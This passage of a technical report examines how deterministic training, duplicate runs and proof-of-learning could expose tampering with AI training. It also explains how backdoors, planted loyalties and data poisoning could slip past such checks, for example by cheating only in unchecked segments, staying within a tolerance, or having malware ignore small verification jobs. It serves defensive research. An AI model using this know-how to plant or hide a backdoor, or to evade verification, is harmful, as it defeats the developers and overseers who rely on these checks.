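Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and *r*ₜ is the new rounding difference in the gradient. The first term usually shrinks the existing difference in directions where the loss curves upwards, but it enlarges the difference in directions where the loss curves downwards. A difference that grew by 0.1% per step would be about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps. The approximation would break down before a difference could grow without limit, but by then the two runs might have quite different weights.

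Some parts of a model can also turn a tiny difference into a large one immediately. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and Zhang and colleagues note that a small change can send a token to different experts. If two next words are almost equally likely, rounding may decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer then depends on that word.

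Rhyner and colleagues measured the combined effect by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an AMD chip and an NVIDIA chip with conventional 4-bit software. Both runs began with the same weights and used the same data in the same order, but their losses differed from the first step. Over 200 steps, the median difference in loss was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest differences were 13% on web text and 20% on code.

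A 0.75% difference in loss could easily hide a backdoor. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, that difference is 0.015 nats, while the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted changed their models' predictions on ordinary text by less than 0.006 nats per token. The chips in this test differed more than those in two identical clusters would, but a developer that compares the losses of two runs still needs to know how much of any difference is due to rounding.

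### Causes outside the arithmetic

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. Fixing the seed makes the program draw the same numbers again, but it does not control the order in which a GPU adds values. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* therefore treats seeded reproducibility, which adds little overhead, and bitwise determinism as separate goals.

Data loading is another cause, because several programs usually prepare examples at once and the contents of each batch may depend on the number of GPUs. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that produces the same overall batches on any number of GPUs, as long as the developer prepares the data in the same way. Such a loader would also make the reordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues easier to spot, because a verifier could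 work out the correct order in advance.

Restarting a run from a checkpoint can also change the result. To prevent this, the checkpoint has to include the position in the dataset and the state of the random number generator, as well as the weights and optimizer state. When Rhyner and colleagues stopped and resumed a run on one GPU, its losses exactly matched those of an uninterrupted run. But if a machine fails and the run continues on fewer GPUs, the sums may be divided differently from then on.

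Hardware can also produce wrong answers without reporting an error. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues write in *OpGuard* that hardware glitches and software bugs can corrupt a run without being noticed until much later. Engineers often look for these problems by comparing the run's loss with that of another run, but loss is too noisy to show where a problem began, so Zhou and colleagues compare exact bits instead. Hardware faults still occur with deterministic software, but they show up as mismatches when someone repeats the work. A mismatch alone does not show whether a fault or an intruder caused it.

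Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the better ones more likely, is the hardest part of training to repeat. Usually one program generates the answers and another updates the weights. The two programs use different kernels and divide the work differently, so they calculate different probabilities for the same text. The model therefore learns from answers that, in effect, a slightly different model wrote. Zhang and colleagues say that this can make training worse or even cause it to collapse.

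The program that generates answers also processes requests in batches, and the number of requests in a batch can affect which kernel it uses. An answer may therefore depend on what else the server was doing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where they always choose the most probable next token. *Batch-invariant* kernels avoid this by giving the same result for a request regardless of what else is in the batch.

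Batch-invariant kernels were slow at first. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version and 34% for a later one by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models. It also reports that the SGLang team, working with another project, achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives settings for the same purpose and demonstrates them on a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

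Large systems often do not wait for every answer before updating the weights. A slow answer may go into a later update, so small differences in timing change what the model learns from. Tools also add variation, because a web page may change between two runs, or a program that the model writes may finish just before a time limit in one run and just after it in another. Cooper and colleagues found a simple example in tests of a Llama model whose standard prompt included the current date. When the tests ran past midnight, up to 38% of the prompts appeared to give different answers on different GPUs, but the cause was the new date.

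Deterministic arithmetic cannot fix any of this, so the developer would have to record every answer, every tool result and the update in which the program used each one. A verifier could then repeat the updates from that record. With deterministic kernels, the verifier could also regenerate the model's text, but would generally have to trust the recorded tool results.

### Three kinds of sameness

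Rhyner and colleagues distinguish three goals, each of which places different demands on the arithmetic.

| Goal | What can change between runs | What the software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run invariance | Nothing | Add numbers in a repeatable order |
| Parallelization invariance | The number of GPUs and how they divide the work | Use an order that does not depend on the division, or add without rounding |
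| Hardware invariance | The model or maker of the GPU | Use the same order and rounding on every chip, or add without rounding until the end |

Run-to-run invariance is enough for a developer that repeats a job on an identical cluster. An outside verifier may have fewer GPUs or a different kind, and would then need invariance to GPU count, GPU type, or both.

### The same machines

Developers who want bit-identical results on the same machines mainly have to replace atomic additions with additions in a fixed order and stop the software from changing kernels. PyTorch's deterministic mode uses deterministic operations when available and otherwise reports an error. Yang and colleagues note that its guarantee covers only one PyTorch release on one platform.

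Attention has been one of the parts of training that slow down more when made deterministic. FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, has a deterministic mode in which the multiprocessors take turns adding to each total, which leaves many of them idle. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduced the speed of attention's gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. A whole training run slows down less because it includes a lot of other work.

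The DASH method keeps the additions in a fixed order but schedules them so that multiprocessors spend less time waiting. If four multiprocessors each have to contribute to four totals and all start with the first, three of them have to wait. DASH has each one start with a different total and then move on to the next, so no two need the same total at once. In language models, each token attends only to earlier tokens, which makes some jobs longer than others, so one version of DASH pairs long jobs with short ones.

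DASH made attention's gradient calculation up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. Even if this gain applied to the case with the 37.9% loss, the calculation would be about 20% slower than without determinism. Over a whole model block, which includes other operations, DASH saved about 5% on average. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say this matches the company's experience on thousands of GPUs. The theoretically best schedule was not always fastest in practice, because it sometimes needed more of the chip's fastest memory than was available.

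Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, also has a deterministic mode. Rhyner and colleagues cite an NVIDIA post from October 2026 that reports only 2% overhead. They list the mode as giving run-to-run invariance but not the other two kinds, so the result could change with a different number of GPUs.

The largest published example is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It describes deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for a family of models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek wanted the same bits in pretraining, post-training and deployment, which led to several changes:

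- **Attention gradients:** Each multiprocessor adds its results to its own area of memory, and the program then combines these areas in a fixed order.
- **Mixture-of-experts gradients:** The program decides the order of the tokens in advance and gives each sending GPU a separate area of memory. Before this, GPUs competed for places in the same area.
- **Matrix multiplication:** DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library and mostly stopped splitting long sums within a GPU. In one place where it still splits them, it stores each piece separately and adds the pieces in a fixed order afterwards.
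- **Generating text:** One kernel handles most sequences on a single multiprocessor each, while another spreads the last few over several to keep the GPU busy. DeepSeek designed both to add in the same order.
- **Compilation:** The compiler no longer uses mathematical shortcuts that change the result unless a programmer asks for them.

DeepSeek says that the slowdown is minimal and that its matrix multiplication is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases. It gives no overall figure for how much longer the run took, but this is still good evidence that determinism is practical at very large scale. DeepSeek used determinism to make hardware and software faults easier to find and to trace sudden jumps in the loss to their cause, not for security. Developers therefore have a reason to adopt it even if they never intend to let anyone check their training.

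### A different number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels remove only some of the differences caused by changing the number of GPUs. They make the model's output for each token independent of the other tokens in the batch. But the gradient for a weight is a sum over all the tokens, and dividing the tokens differently among the GPUs can still change the order in which their contributions are added.

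One solution is to decide on a grouping that every arrangement of GPUs has to follow. Zhang and colleagues use a binary tree. For eight numbers, it would be

((*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₃ + *x*₄)) + ((*x*₅ + *x*₆) + (*x*₇ + *x*₈))

One GPU can do all the additions, two can do half each and combine the results, or four can do one pair each. The grouping stays the same, so the rounding does too. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for one, two, four or eight GPUs, and used it to make the program that generates answers in reinforcement learning agree exactly with the one that updates the weights. According to Rhyner and colleagues, the method adds 22% to 63% to the running time.

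Fixing the order of addition also restricts the autotuner, which might otherwise switch to a faster kernel that adds in a different order. Yang and colleagues built a tool that identifies which compiled kernels are certain to give the same bits, so the autotuner can choose the fastest of those. They also worked out cuBLAS's order of addition without its source code and wrote kernels that matched it exactly on three recent NVIDIA chips, except where cuBLAS had a bug. This could help a verifier reproduce a run without relying on a closed library, although matching matrix multiplication does not guarantee that the rest of the run will match.

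### Different chips

Even in a fixed order, sums can differ between chips that round differently. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by doing the sums with the GPU's ordinary arithmetic instructions instead of its tensor cores. These instructions follow a published standard, so they give the same answer on every chip. Their matrix multiplications matched exactly on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but they tested this only for running models. Training depends much more on tensor cores for speed, so it would probably slow down far more without them. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a replay system that does work for training across different hardware, takes about five times as long as optimized PyTorch.

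Rhyner and colleagues found a method for 4-bit training, called CertiSum, that needs less compute. It relies on the fact that a sum without rounding has the same answer in any order. In MXFP4, each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with 31 others. If two rows of numbers each have a single shared scale, every product is a whole-number multiple of the same small unit, and no product exceeds 144 units. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, so the GPU can add at least 116,000 such products without rounding.

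In practice, the scales vary along each row, so CertiSum has to check whether rounding could have occurred. Let *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ be the numbers in two rows, expressed as whole numbers of units. No rounding can occur if the sum of |*a*ₖ*b*ₖ| is less than 2²⁴. Calculating this for every output would be slow, so CertiSum first uses an upper limit that is easier to find:

Σ|*a*ₖ*b*ₖ| ≤ (Σ|*a*ₖ|) × max|*b*ₖ|

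CertiSum can calculate the sum and the maximum once for each row and reuse them for many outputs. If the limit is below 2²⁴, it keeps the GPU's fast answer. Otherwise, it tries more precise checks and, if those also fail, recalculates the answer exactly. On web text, 99.2% of the matrix outputs needed no more than 24 bits. Some operations, including attention, rarely pass the checks, so CertiSum calculates them exactly from the start. When several GPUs share a sum, they keep their partial results exact and round only after combining them.

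Rhyner and colleagues used a program with exact sums to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips, using one GPU and then four. The losses matched exactly at every step, as did the hashes of the final weights and optimizer state. In a second test, on AMD chips only, they changed the number of GPUs or the division of work every 40 steps, and the results still matched those of a single GPU. A similar program without exact sums began to differ at step 41, just after the first change, and its loss was eventually off by up to 4.2%.

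Each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer with CertiSum than with the similar program for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones. CertiSum was still usually faster than BF16 training for larger inputs, because 4-bit arithmetic is much quicker. A developer that already trains in BF16 might therefore get exact results without losing speed, if 4-bit training produces a good enough model. CertiSum's steps also took 16% to 22% longer on computer code than on web text, because it had to do more exact calculation.

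### A full frontier run

For pretraining on identical hardware, determinism is now mostly an engineering choice. The developer has to make it before the run starts, because a run that uses atomic additions leaves no record of their order. The provenance record also needs to include everything that affects the order of additions. Heron's attestation, for example, leaves out how the GPUs divided the work, which kernels they used and how they combined their results.

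Nobody appears to have published a case of an outside party replaying a full frontier run and getting the same weights. DeepSeek's kernels come closest in scale, but the evidence for them comes from DeepSeek itself. CertiSum's test across AMD and NVIDIA chips used at most four GPUs and about 820,000 tokens. DeepSeek's largest model trained on about 40 million times as many, and in a run that long, a failed machine, a software update or a silent fault is far more likely to change the result. Reinforcement learning with tools is even harder to repeat, because a verifier cannot recreate a web page as it was when the model read it.

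## Could a second, parallel training run expose tampering?

SolarWinds now builds its software more than once and compares the results. Deterministic kernels make the same check possible for training, at least on two clusters of the same kind. A second run would expose an intruder who tampered with only one cluster. But it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier, and it would repeat any tampering in the data or code that both runs use. A developer can repeat just the last stages of the pipeline for a tiny fraction of the price, though this covers fewer attacks.

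### The price of a duplicate

The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that this took 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating the run would cost

246 million × $2 = $492 million

A second method, based on how fast the chips lose value and how much electricity they use, also gave about $490 million. Both methods depend on xAI's vague public statements, so the estimate could be far from the true figure, and newer models may have cost more.

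By comparison, duplicating a 20-minute software build on a server rented at $3 an hour would cost $1.

A developer that waited for the first run to finish before starting the second would also delay its model by months. Epoch AI estimates that one OpenAI run occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. To avoid the delay, the developer would need another cluster at the same time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that GPUs without a long contract had sold out. A second Grok 4 run would cost $418 million at the October price and $578 million at the March price. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of training runs at cloud prices had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2016.

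Still, a duplicate run would add only a fraction of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about 10% of that went on the final runs that produced released models, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Repeating every final run would have added roughly a tenth to OpenAI's bill. The share spent on final runs was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 20 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's run. The richest developers could afford a duplicate if they thought it would catch enough tampering.

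### An exact duplicate

A developer can run the same job on two clusters, with the same seeds, data order and deterministic kernels. Each cluster hashes every checkpoint it saves, and a separate machine compares the hashes. If an intruder edits a checkpoint, swaps a data file or reorders the batches on one cluster, the next pair of hashes will differ. The developer finds out within hours, while the run is still going. The final hash can also reveal a model swap, because the substitute's hash won't match the one from either cluster.

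A mismatch could also come from a hardware fault. To find out which cluster went wrong, the developer can load the last matching checkpoint on a third set of machines and repeat the steps that followed. A 100-day run with hourly checkpoints has 2,400 one-hour segments, so repeating one segment of a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $200,000. Engineers would then need to investigate only one hour of activity on one cluster.

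Some differences don't matter. SolarWinds ships one product in a Microsoft installer format that differs with every build, so the company compares the Java components inside, which hold all the code that runs. An AI developer could likewise compare weights and optimizer state and ignore timestamps in the surrounding files.

Other practical problems are harder. When engineers change a run partway through, the change has to reach both clusters at the same step. Reinforcement learning with tools needs a shared record of what the tools returned, and a false entry in that record would affect both runs. The second cluster also holds a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to steal them.

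### Two runs with different seeds

A developer that can't repeat a run exactly could train a second model from a different random start and compare how the two behave. The weights would have little in common, but their benchmark scores should be close. This would help against subtle sabotage by giving the developer some idea of how well an untampered model should perform.

The comparison needs a margin because even honest runs differ by chance. If their scores vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2·*σ*, and only a gap of at least about 2.8*σ* would be unusual at the conventional 5% level. If *σ* is half a percentage point, that threshold is 1.4 points, so sabotage that lowers the score by one point could easily go unnoticed. Two runs are also too few for the developer to estimate *σ* reliably. A backdoor would be even harder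 to find because it needn't affect ordinary scores at all.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested whether statistics from the training process are more revealing. In their system, one scientist trains a model and another verifies it. Both follow a "blueprint" that fixes the dataset, model design and settings. The verifier checks the run in two ways:

1. **Statistics.** The verifier trains a reference model on part of the data and records 15 or 16 statistics at each step, such as the size of the gradient. A detector learns what these normally look like and judges the statistics that the scientist submits.
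2. **Recomputation.** The verifier picks ten segments of 50 steps at random, reruns each from the scientist's saved checkpoint, and checks whether the weights end up in nearly the same place.

Nguyen and colleagues trained 2,700 models for the scientist's side, each with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The scientist trained some models honestly. For others, the scientist flipped the signs of some gradient values, corrupted 10% to 50% of the training examples, or stopped the run early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics.

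The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious runs the system rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40.

| Model | F1, both checks | F1, statistics alone after tuning | Honest runs rejected, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of particle-physics data | 0.966 | 0.558 | 0% |
| Classifier of cat and dog pictures | 0.906 | 0.433 | 4.4% |
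| Autoencoder, which reconstructs handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0.609 | 0% |

Recomputation alone matched the combined score for two of the models and slightly exceeded it for the cat and dog classifier.

The statistics were best at detecting flipped gradient signs. One of them, the *effective signal*, is the square of the average gradient value divided by the average of the squared values. Flipping a share *s* of the signs doesn't change the squares but multiplies the average by 1 − 2*s*, so the effective signal falls to (1 − 2*s*)² of its untampered value. That is 64% when *s* is 10% and 16% when *s* is 30%. The system flagged a run when its effective signal was below 40% of the verifier's own value, so it detected every run with 30% or more of the signs flipped and missed most of those with 10%.

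The statistics barely helped identify fabricated runs. The detectors scored a random fabricated run as more suspicious than a random honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recomputation caught every run that was half fabricated. When only a tenth of a run was fabricated, between 31% and 47% of runs passed both checks, mostly because none of the ten recomputed segments fell in the fabricated part.

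These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to protect a frontier run by comparing statistics. A model swap resembles a fabricated run in that the statistics are genuine but belong to a different model. The experiment also used crude data poisoning that affected at least 10% of the examples, while a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference run. The recomputation took less than a second and a half. So the reference run took most of the time but contributed little, at least against these attacks on very small models. However, SciCheck recomputes only a few segments, so if a scientist tampered with just one, the verifier would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of picking it.

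### A small copy

Training a smaller model on the same pipeline is much cheaper, since cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. A copy of Grok 4 with 1% of the parameters and 1% of the text would cost about $49,000.

A random 1% of the text would contain only two or three of 250 poisoned documents, probably too few to create a backdoor. Training a small model on all the text would cost about $4.9 million and include all 250. But Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poison faster, so the small model could still fail to reveal the tampering. Testers would also have to find the trigger.

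A small copy is more useful for checking the machines. If two clusters run the same small job deterministically and get different weights, something is wrong with one of them. This would catch a tampered library that affects every job, but malware on a training cluster could evade the check by ignoring small jobs, much as SUNSPOT acted only when it recognized an Orion build.

### Repeating only the last stages

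The final steps between training and release take far less computing to repeat than pretraining. Format conversion copies the weights into a different layout. Merging combines several fine-tuned models, often by averaging their weights. Quantization rounds the weights. With a fixed order of operations, each step should give the same bits every time. Liu and Tsai's work on GGUF files shows that quantization is already close to reproducible in this way if publishers record the right settings.

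Short fine-tuning jobs are also affordable. Denain and Wu convert training compute into money with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, has 100 billion parameters, and its two million post-training conversations average 500 tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass needs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, running at 25% utilization, would need about 670 hours. At $2 an hour, the duplicate run would cost about $1,350. Long reinforcement learning phases are much more expensive, because they use the GPUs less efficiently and the model has to write all the answers.

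Repeating these stages would reveal a malicious quantizer on one machine, or an insider who secretly fine-tuned Heron and replaced the approved version with the result. A second team would start from the recorded base checkpoint, repeat the recorded job and get a hash that differs from the tampered model's. This is an obvious precaution at a cost of a few thousand dollars, and it covers the part of the pipeline where an insider can plant a specific behaviour most precisely. It would not reveal tampering that happened before the base checkpoint, because both teams start from it.

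### What both runs share

Even a perfect duplicate of the whole run has a similar blind spot. The argument goes like this:

- A training run produces weights from a recipe (the data, code, settings and seeds) and an environment (the machines and the software on them).
- If two deterministic runs follow the same recipe in different environments and produce different weights, something went wrong in at least one of the environments.
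- If they produce the same weights, nothing that happened in only one environment changed the result.
- A match therefore says nothing about tampering in the recipe, or in any part of the environment that both runs have in common.

Recomputation caught every poisoned run in SciCheck because the verifier had a clean copy of the data. If someone had poisoned the dataset named in the blueprint, the verifier would have trained on the same data and accepted the result.

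| Where the tampering is | Would the two runs differ? | What would have to be separate |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint edited on one cluster | Yes | Storage and login credentials |
| Code swapped while one job is running | Yes | Administration of the clusters |
| Poisoned documents in the dataset | No | Data collection and filtering |
| Malicious loss code in an approved library | No | The library itself |
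| A compromised compiler on both clusters | No | The compiler |
| A flaw built into the chips | No | The chip design |

A second training run on the same data would not expose data poisoning. This is a serious limit, because Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned pretraining and post-training data the main ways to attack a model. They describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. If DeepSeek had trained R1 twice on the same data, both copies would have had the same weakness.

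Software has this problem too. If an outside component were compromised, all of SolarWinds' parallel builds would include it. SolarWinds treats this as a separate risk from the attack it suffered, and handles it by keeping its own store of dependencies and scanning them.

### How separate the two environments need to be

The simplest way to separate the two clusters is to have different people run them, using different passwords. Suppose an intruder has a hypothetical 5% chance of getting into each cluster. If the two break-ins are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the same administrator account opens both clusters, the chance of both stays close to 5%, and the second run adds almost no protection.

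SolarWinds lets its developers control what they build but not how the company validates it. It rejected two commercial build services because developers would have defined every step, including the checks. Jobs reach its isolated validation environment only through a restricted channel. The equivalent for training would be a second cluster with its own staff, where the researchers who launched the run could not log in or change the comparison.

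The second environment should also look up its inputs independently. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker made the release system fetch the source from the wrong repository. A second build with its own record of the correct address would have produced a different package. If it had taken the address from the first system, the two packages would have matched.

Separate tools are harder to arrange. Software developers face a similar problem with compilers, because a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor into every program it compiles, including new copies of itself. David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, which checks for this using a second compiler from an unrelated source. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program then compiles that source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and originally compiled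 itself, the final output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in a compatible way.

Diverse double-compiling works because two untampered compilers can produce different bytes that do the same thing, and the second round of compiling removes the difference. Training has no such second round. If the second cluster uses different chips or a different framework, its rounding differs, and the difference stays in the weights. The developer therefore usually has to choose between using different tools and being able to compare the weights exactly.

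CertiSum could allow a second training run to expose tampered chips, since it gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA hardware in a short test. If one run uses AMD chips and the other NVIDIA, a fault or backdoor in one maker's chips should show up as a mismatch in the weights. Both runs would still depend on CertiSum's own code.

Data is the hardest part to separate. Two teams could collect and filter their own datasets, but the resulting models would differ even without tampering, and poisoned documents on the public web might end up in both datasets. A more modest option is to repeat the data preparation from the same raw files and check that the finished datasets match exactly. This would reveal documents that someone added during cleaning, but not poisoned documents that were already in the raw files.

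### A proposal for reproducible model builds

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* proposes a standard for reproducible builds of AI models. Its main concern is open-source AI, where users currently can't confirm that a model came from the ingredients its developer published. The proposal has seven requirements. Four resemble software practice:

- Developers list every input exactly, including the full dataset and the optimizer state at each checkpoint.
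- They make training deterministic, or state how large a numerical difference they will accept and how to test for it.
- They specify the hardware and software, or supply libraries that remove the differences between systems.
- Independent organizations retrain models and publish the hashes.

Future systems that improve themselves would also have to keep a signed log of their changes and ensure that their new training code remains reproducible. The paper describes this second requirement as a research target that no existing design clearly meets. The seventh requirement is that the whole scheme be affordable.

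The most obvious objection is cost, and the paper accepts that most organizations could not reproduce a trillion-parameter model at 2026 prices. It suggests starting with small, specialized models and letting outsiders rebuild only parts of larger runs. It also considers the objection that such rules would favour large companies, which can more easily pay for compliance. In response, it proposes scaling the requirements to model size and having a neutral consortium do the checking.

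That seems reasonable for small open models. For frontier developers, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than money, because outsiders can't rebuild a model whose training data is private. Even an open developer may be unable to publish its exact dataset, since text from the web can contain personal information or copyrighted work. Under the paper's proposal, checkers could also just run a finished model and publish hashes of its answers. This would confirm that the weights produce those answers, but not how they were trained.

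The allowance for numerical differences is the riskiest part for security. SciCheck needed one because its cat and dog classifier did not train identically each time. It measured error as the distance between the recomputed and submitted weights, divided by the distance the weights had moved during the segment. For that classifier, the permitted error ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One segment with a limit of 0.65 passed even though the scientist had skipped 15 of its 50 steps.

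## How does proof-of-learning check a claimed training history?

Most of SciCheck's accuracy came from rerunning short pieces of training, which took far less computation than a second full run. The technique comes from *proof-of-learning*, a protocol in which a *prover*, who claims to have trained a model in a certain way, logs the history of the run, and a *verifier* checks the claim by recomputing selected parts of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Proof-of-Learning* so that the owner of a stolen model could prove that they had trained it, and so that a developer who rented other people's machines could check that those machines had done the training correctly.

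Proof-of-learning is a good way to catch someone who faked a large part of a training run. It is much less likely to catch an intruder who altered only a few steps, which is what an AI version of the SolarWinds attack would probably look like.

### What the prover logs

Jia and colleagues describe a training step as

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − *ηg*ₜ + *z*ₜ

Here *W*ₜ stands for the weights after *t* steps, *η* is the step size, *g*ₜ is the gradient on the next batch, and *z*ₜ is the small error from the hardware and its software. The next weights depend only on the current weights, the batch, the settings and that error. A verifier can therefore rerun the steps after any checkpoint without repeating the earlier ones.

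To make this possible, the prover records:

- which training examples went into each batch;
- a hash of those examples;
- the settings at each step, such as the step size;
- the weights, once every *n* steps.

These records and the training code form a *training transcript*. The prover encrypts the transcript so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief then can't copy the transcript and claim to have had it first. A prover with private data can publish only hashes of its training examples and hand over the examples when the verifier asks.

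The original protocol saves only the weights. *OVIG* (2026), a later protocol, also saves the optimizer state, which a verifier needs to rerun training with Adam.

### How the verifier checks the log

Rerunning the steps between two recorded checkpoints to see whether the second follows from the first is called *segment recomputation*. In the protocol, the verifier:

1. checks the signature and decrypts the transcript;
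2. checks that the starting weights are either random or come with a proof-of-learning of their own;
3. measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the *Q* segments with the largest distances in each epoch (one pass through the data);
4. hashes the training examples for those segments and compares the results with the logged hashes;
5. loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and reruns its *n* steps;
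6. measures the distance *d* between the weights it gets, *W*′, and the logged weights, *W*, and rejects the proof if *d*(*W*′, *W*) is greater than a tolerance *δ* for any segment.

Step 2 is meant to stop a thief from taking a finished model, training it a little more, and claiming to have started from very lucky random weights. The verifier uses a statistical test to compare each layer's claimed starting weights with the random distribution the prover named. In experiments with two image classifiers, at least one layer failed this test after an average of seven training steps in the smaller network and one in the larger, when both were still barely better than guessing.

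The distance between two lists of weights can be measured as ordinary straight-line distance. The tolerance must be larger than the error in an honest rerun but smaller than the distance between two models that different people trained independently. Jia and colleagues recommend calibrating the tolerance for each type of model and hardware.

If an epoch has *m* steps, the verifier does a fraction *Qn*/*m* of the original training computation. For example, with 390 steps per epoch, a checkpoint every 39 steps and one segment checked per epoch, verification takes 10% as much computation as training.

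### How closely a rerun matched

Jia and colleagues trained the smaller classifier on CIFAR-10 and the larger one on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 categories. Each run lasted 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. They reran the training and divided the error by the distance between two independently trained models. An error of 1 would mean the rerun was no closer to the original than an independently trained model would be.

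For the CIFAR-10 network, rerunning one step at a time gave an error of 0.001, while rerunning all of training from the same starting weights with the same batches gave an error of 0.955. The protocol therefore checks segments, each starting from a logged checkpoint, so that errors from earlier segments don't build up. PyTorch's deterministic operations at the time reduced the error for the whole run only to 0.569. They also slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and didn't help with the larger network. The deterministic kernels that DeepSeek and NVIDIA describe are much better.

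Logging adds little work because developers already save checkpoints. Saving one per epoch kept the error well below 1, so the prover needed no extra storage. But each epoch is then a single segment, so a verifier who checks one segment per epoch has to repeat the whole run. For checking to take less computation than that, the prover has to save checkpoints more often.

The verifier may also see most of the training data. Over *E* epochs, the chance that a given example appears in at least one checked segment is 1 − (1 − *Qn*/*m*)ᴱ. A verifier who reruns 1% of each epoch would see about 87% of the data after 200 epochs. This is less of a problem for a language model trained on each document only once, because rerunning 1% of its training requires about 1% of the text.

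### Exact matching with a hash tree

A year earlier, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) had proposed a similar scheme with no tolerance for differences. Berghoff, who works at Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), had data poisoning in mind. The prover puts the settings, the hashes of the training data, the order of the batches and the checkpoints into a hash tree and signs its Merkle root. The verifier picks some segments, checks that the prover's files belong to the tree, and reruns the training steps. The result has to match the next checkpoint exactly.

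Checking a rerun by exact hash match works only if training is deterministic. Jia and colleagues decided against Merkle trees because rounding errors would make even an honest rerun fail. But the prover can still use a Merkle root to commit to the logged checkpoints, as SciCheck does. The verifier uses the root to confirm that the prover has not changed a checkpoint since logging it, and then measures the distance between the rerun's result and that checkpoint.

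With deterministic training, the verifier can set *δ* to zero. This matters more for detecting tampering than for settling an ownership dispute. Two independently trained models have very different weights, so even a generous tolerance should separate them, but a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights that could fit within that tolerance.

The prover also has to commit to the log before learning which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise, as Berghoff points out, an attacker could safely cheat in the segments that won't be checked. Nguyen and colleagues choose SciCheck's segments using a random value that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

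### Checking a large run without seeing its secrets

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted proof-of-learning for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, including runs in other countries. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) A rule might limit the total amount of computing, forbid certain training data, or require approval for a model that scores too highly on a test of dangerous abilities. Companies would not want to show inspectors their data or weights, so the plan works mostly with hashes:

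1. Built-in software on each AI chip pauses the chip at random moments, saves the part of the model in its memory, and records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript of each run and gives the inspectors only hashes of its contents.
3. The inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer has to supply a transcript that accounts for every snapshot on them.
4. The developer loads the real files into a cluster that both sides trust, which has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, reruns the segments that the inspectors chose, and compares the result with the snapshot.
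5. The cluster tests whether the run followed the rules and reports only whether it passed.

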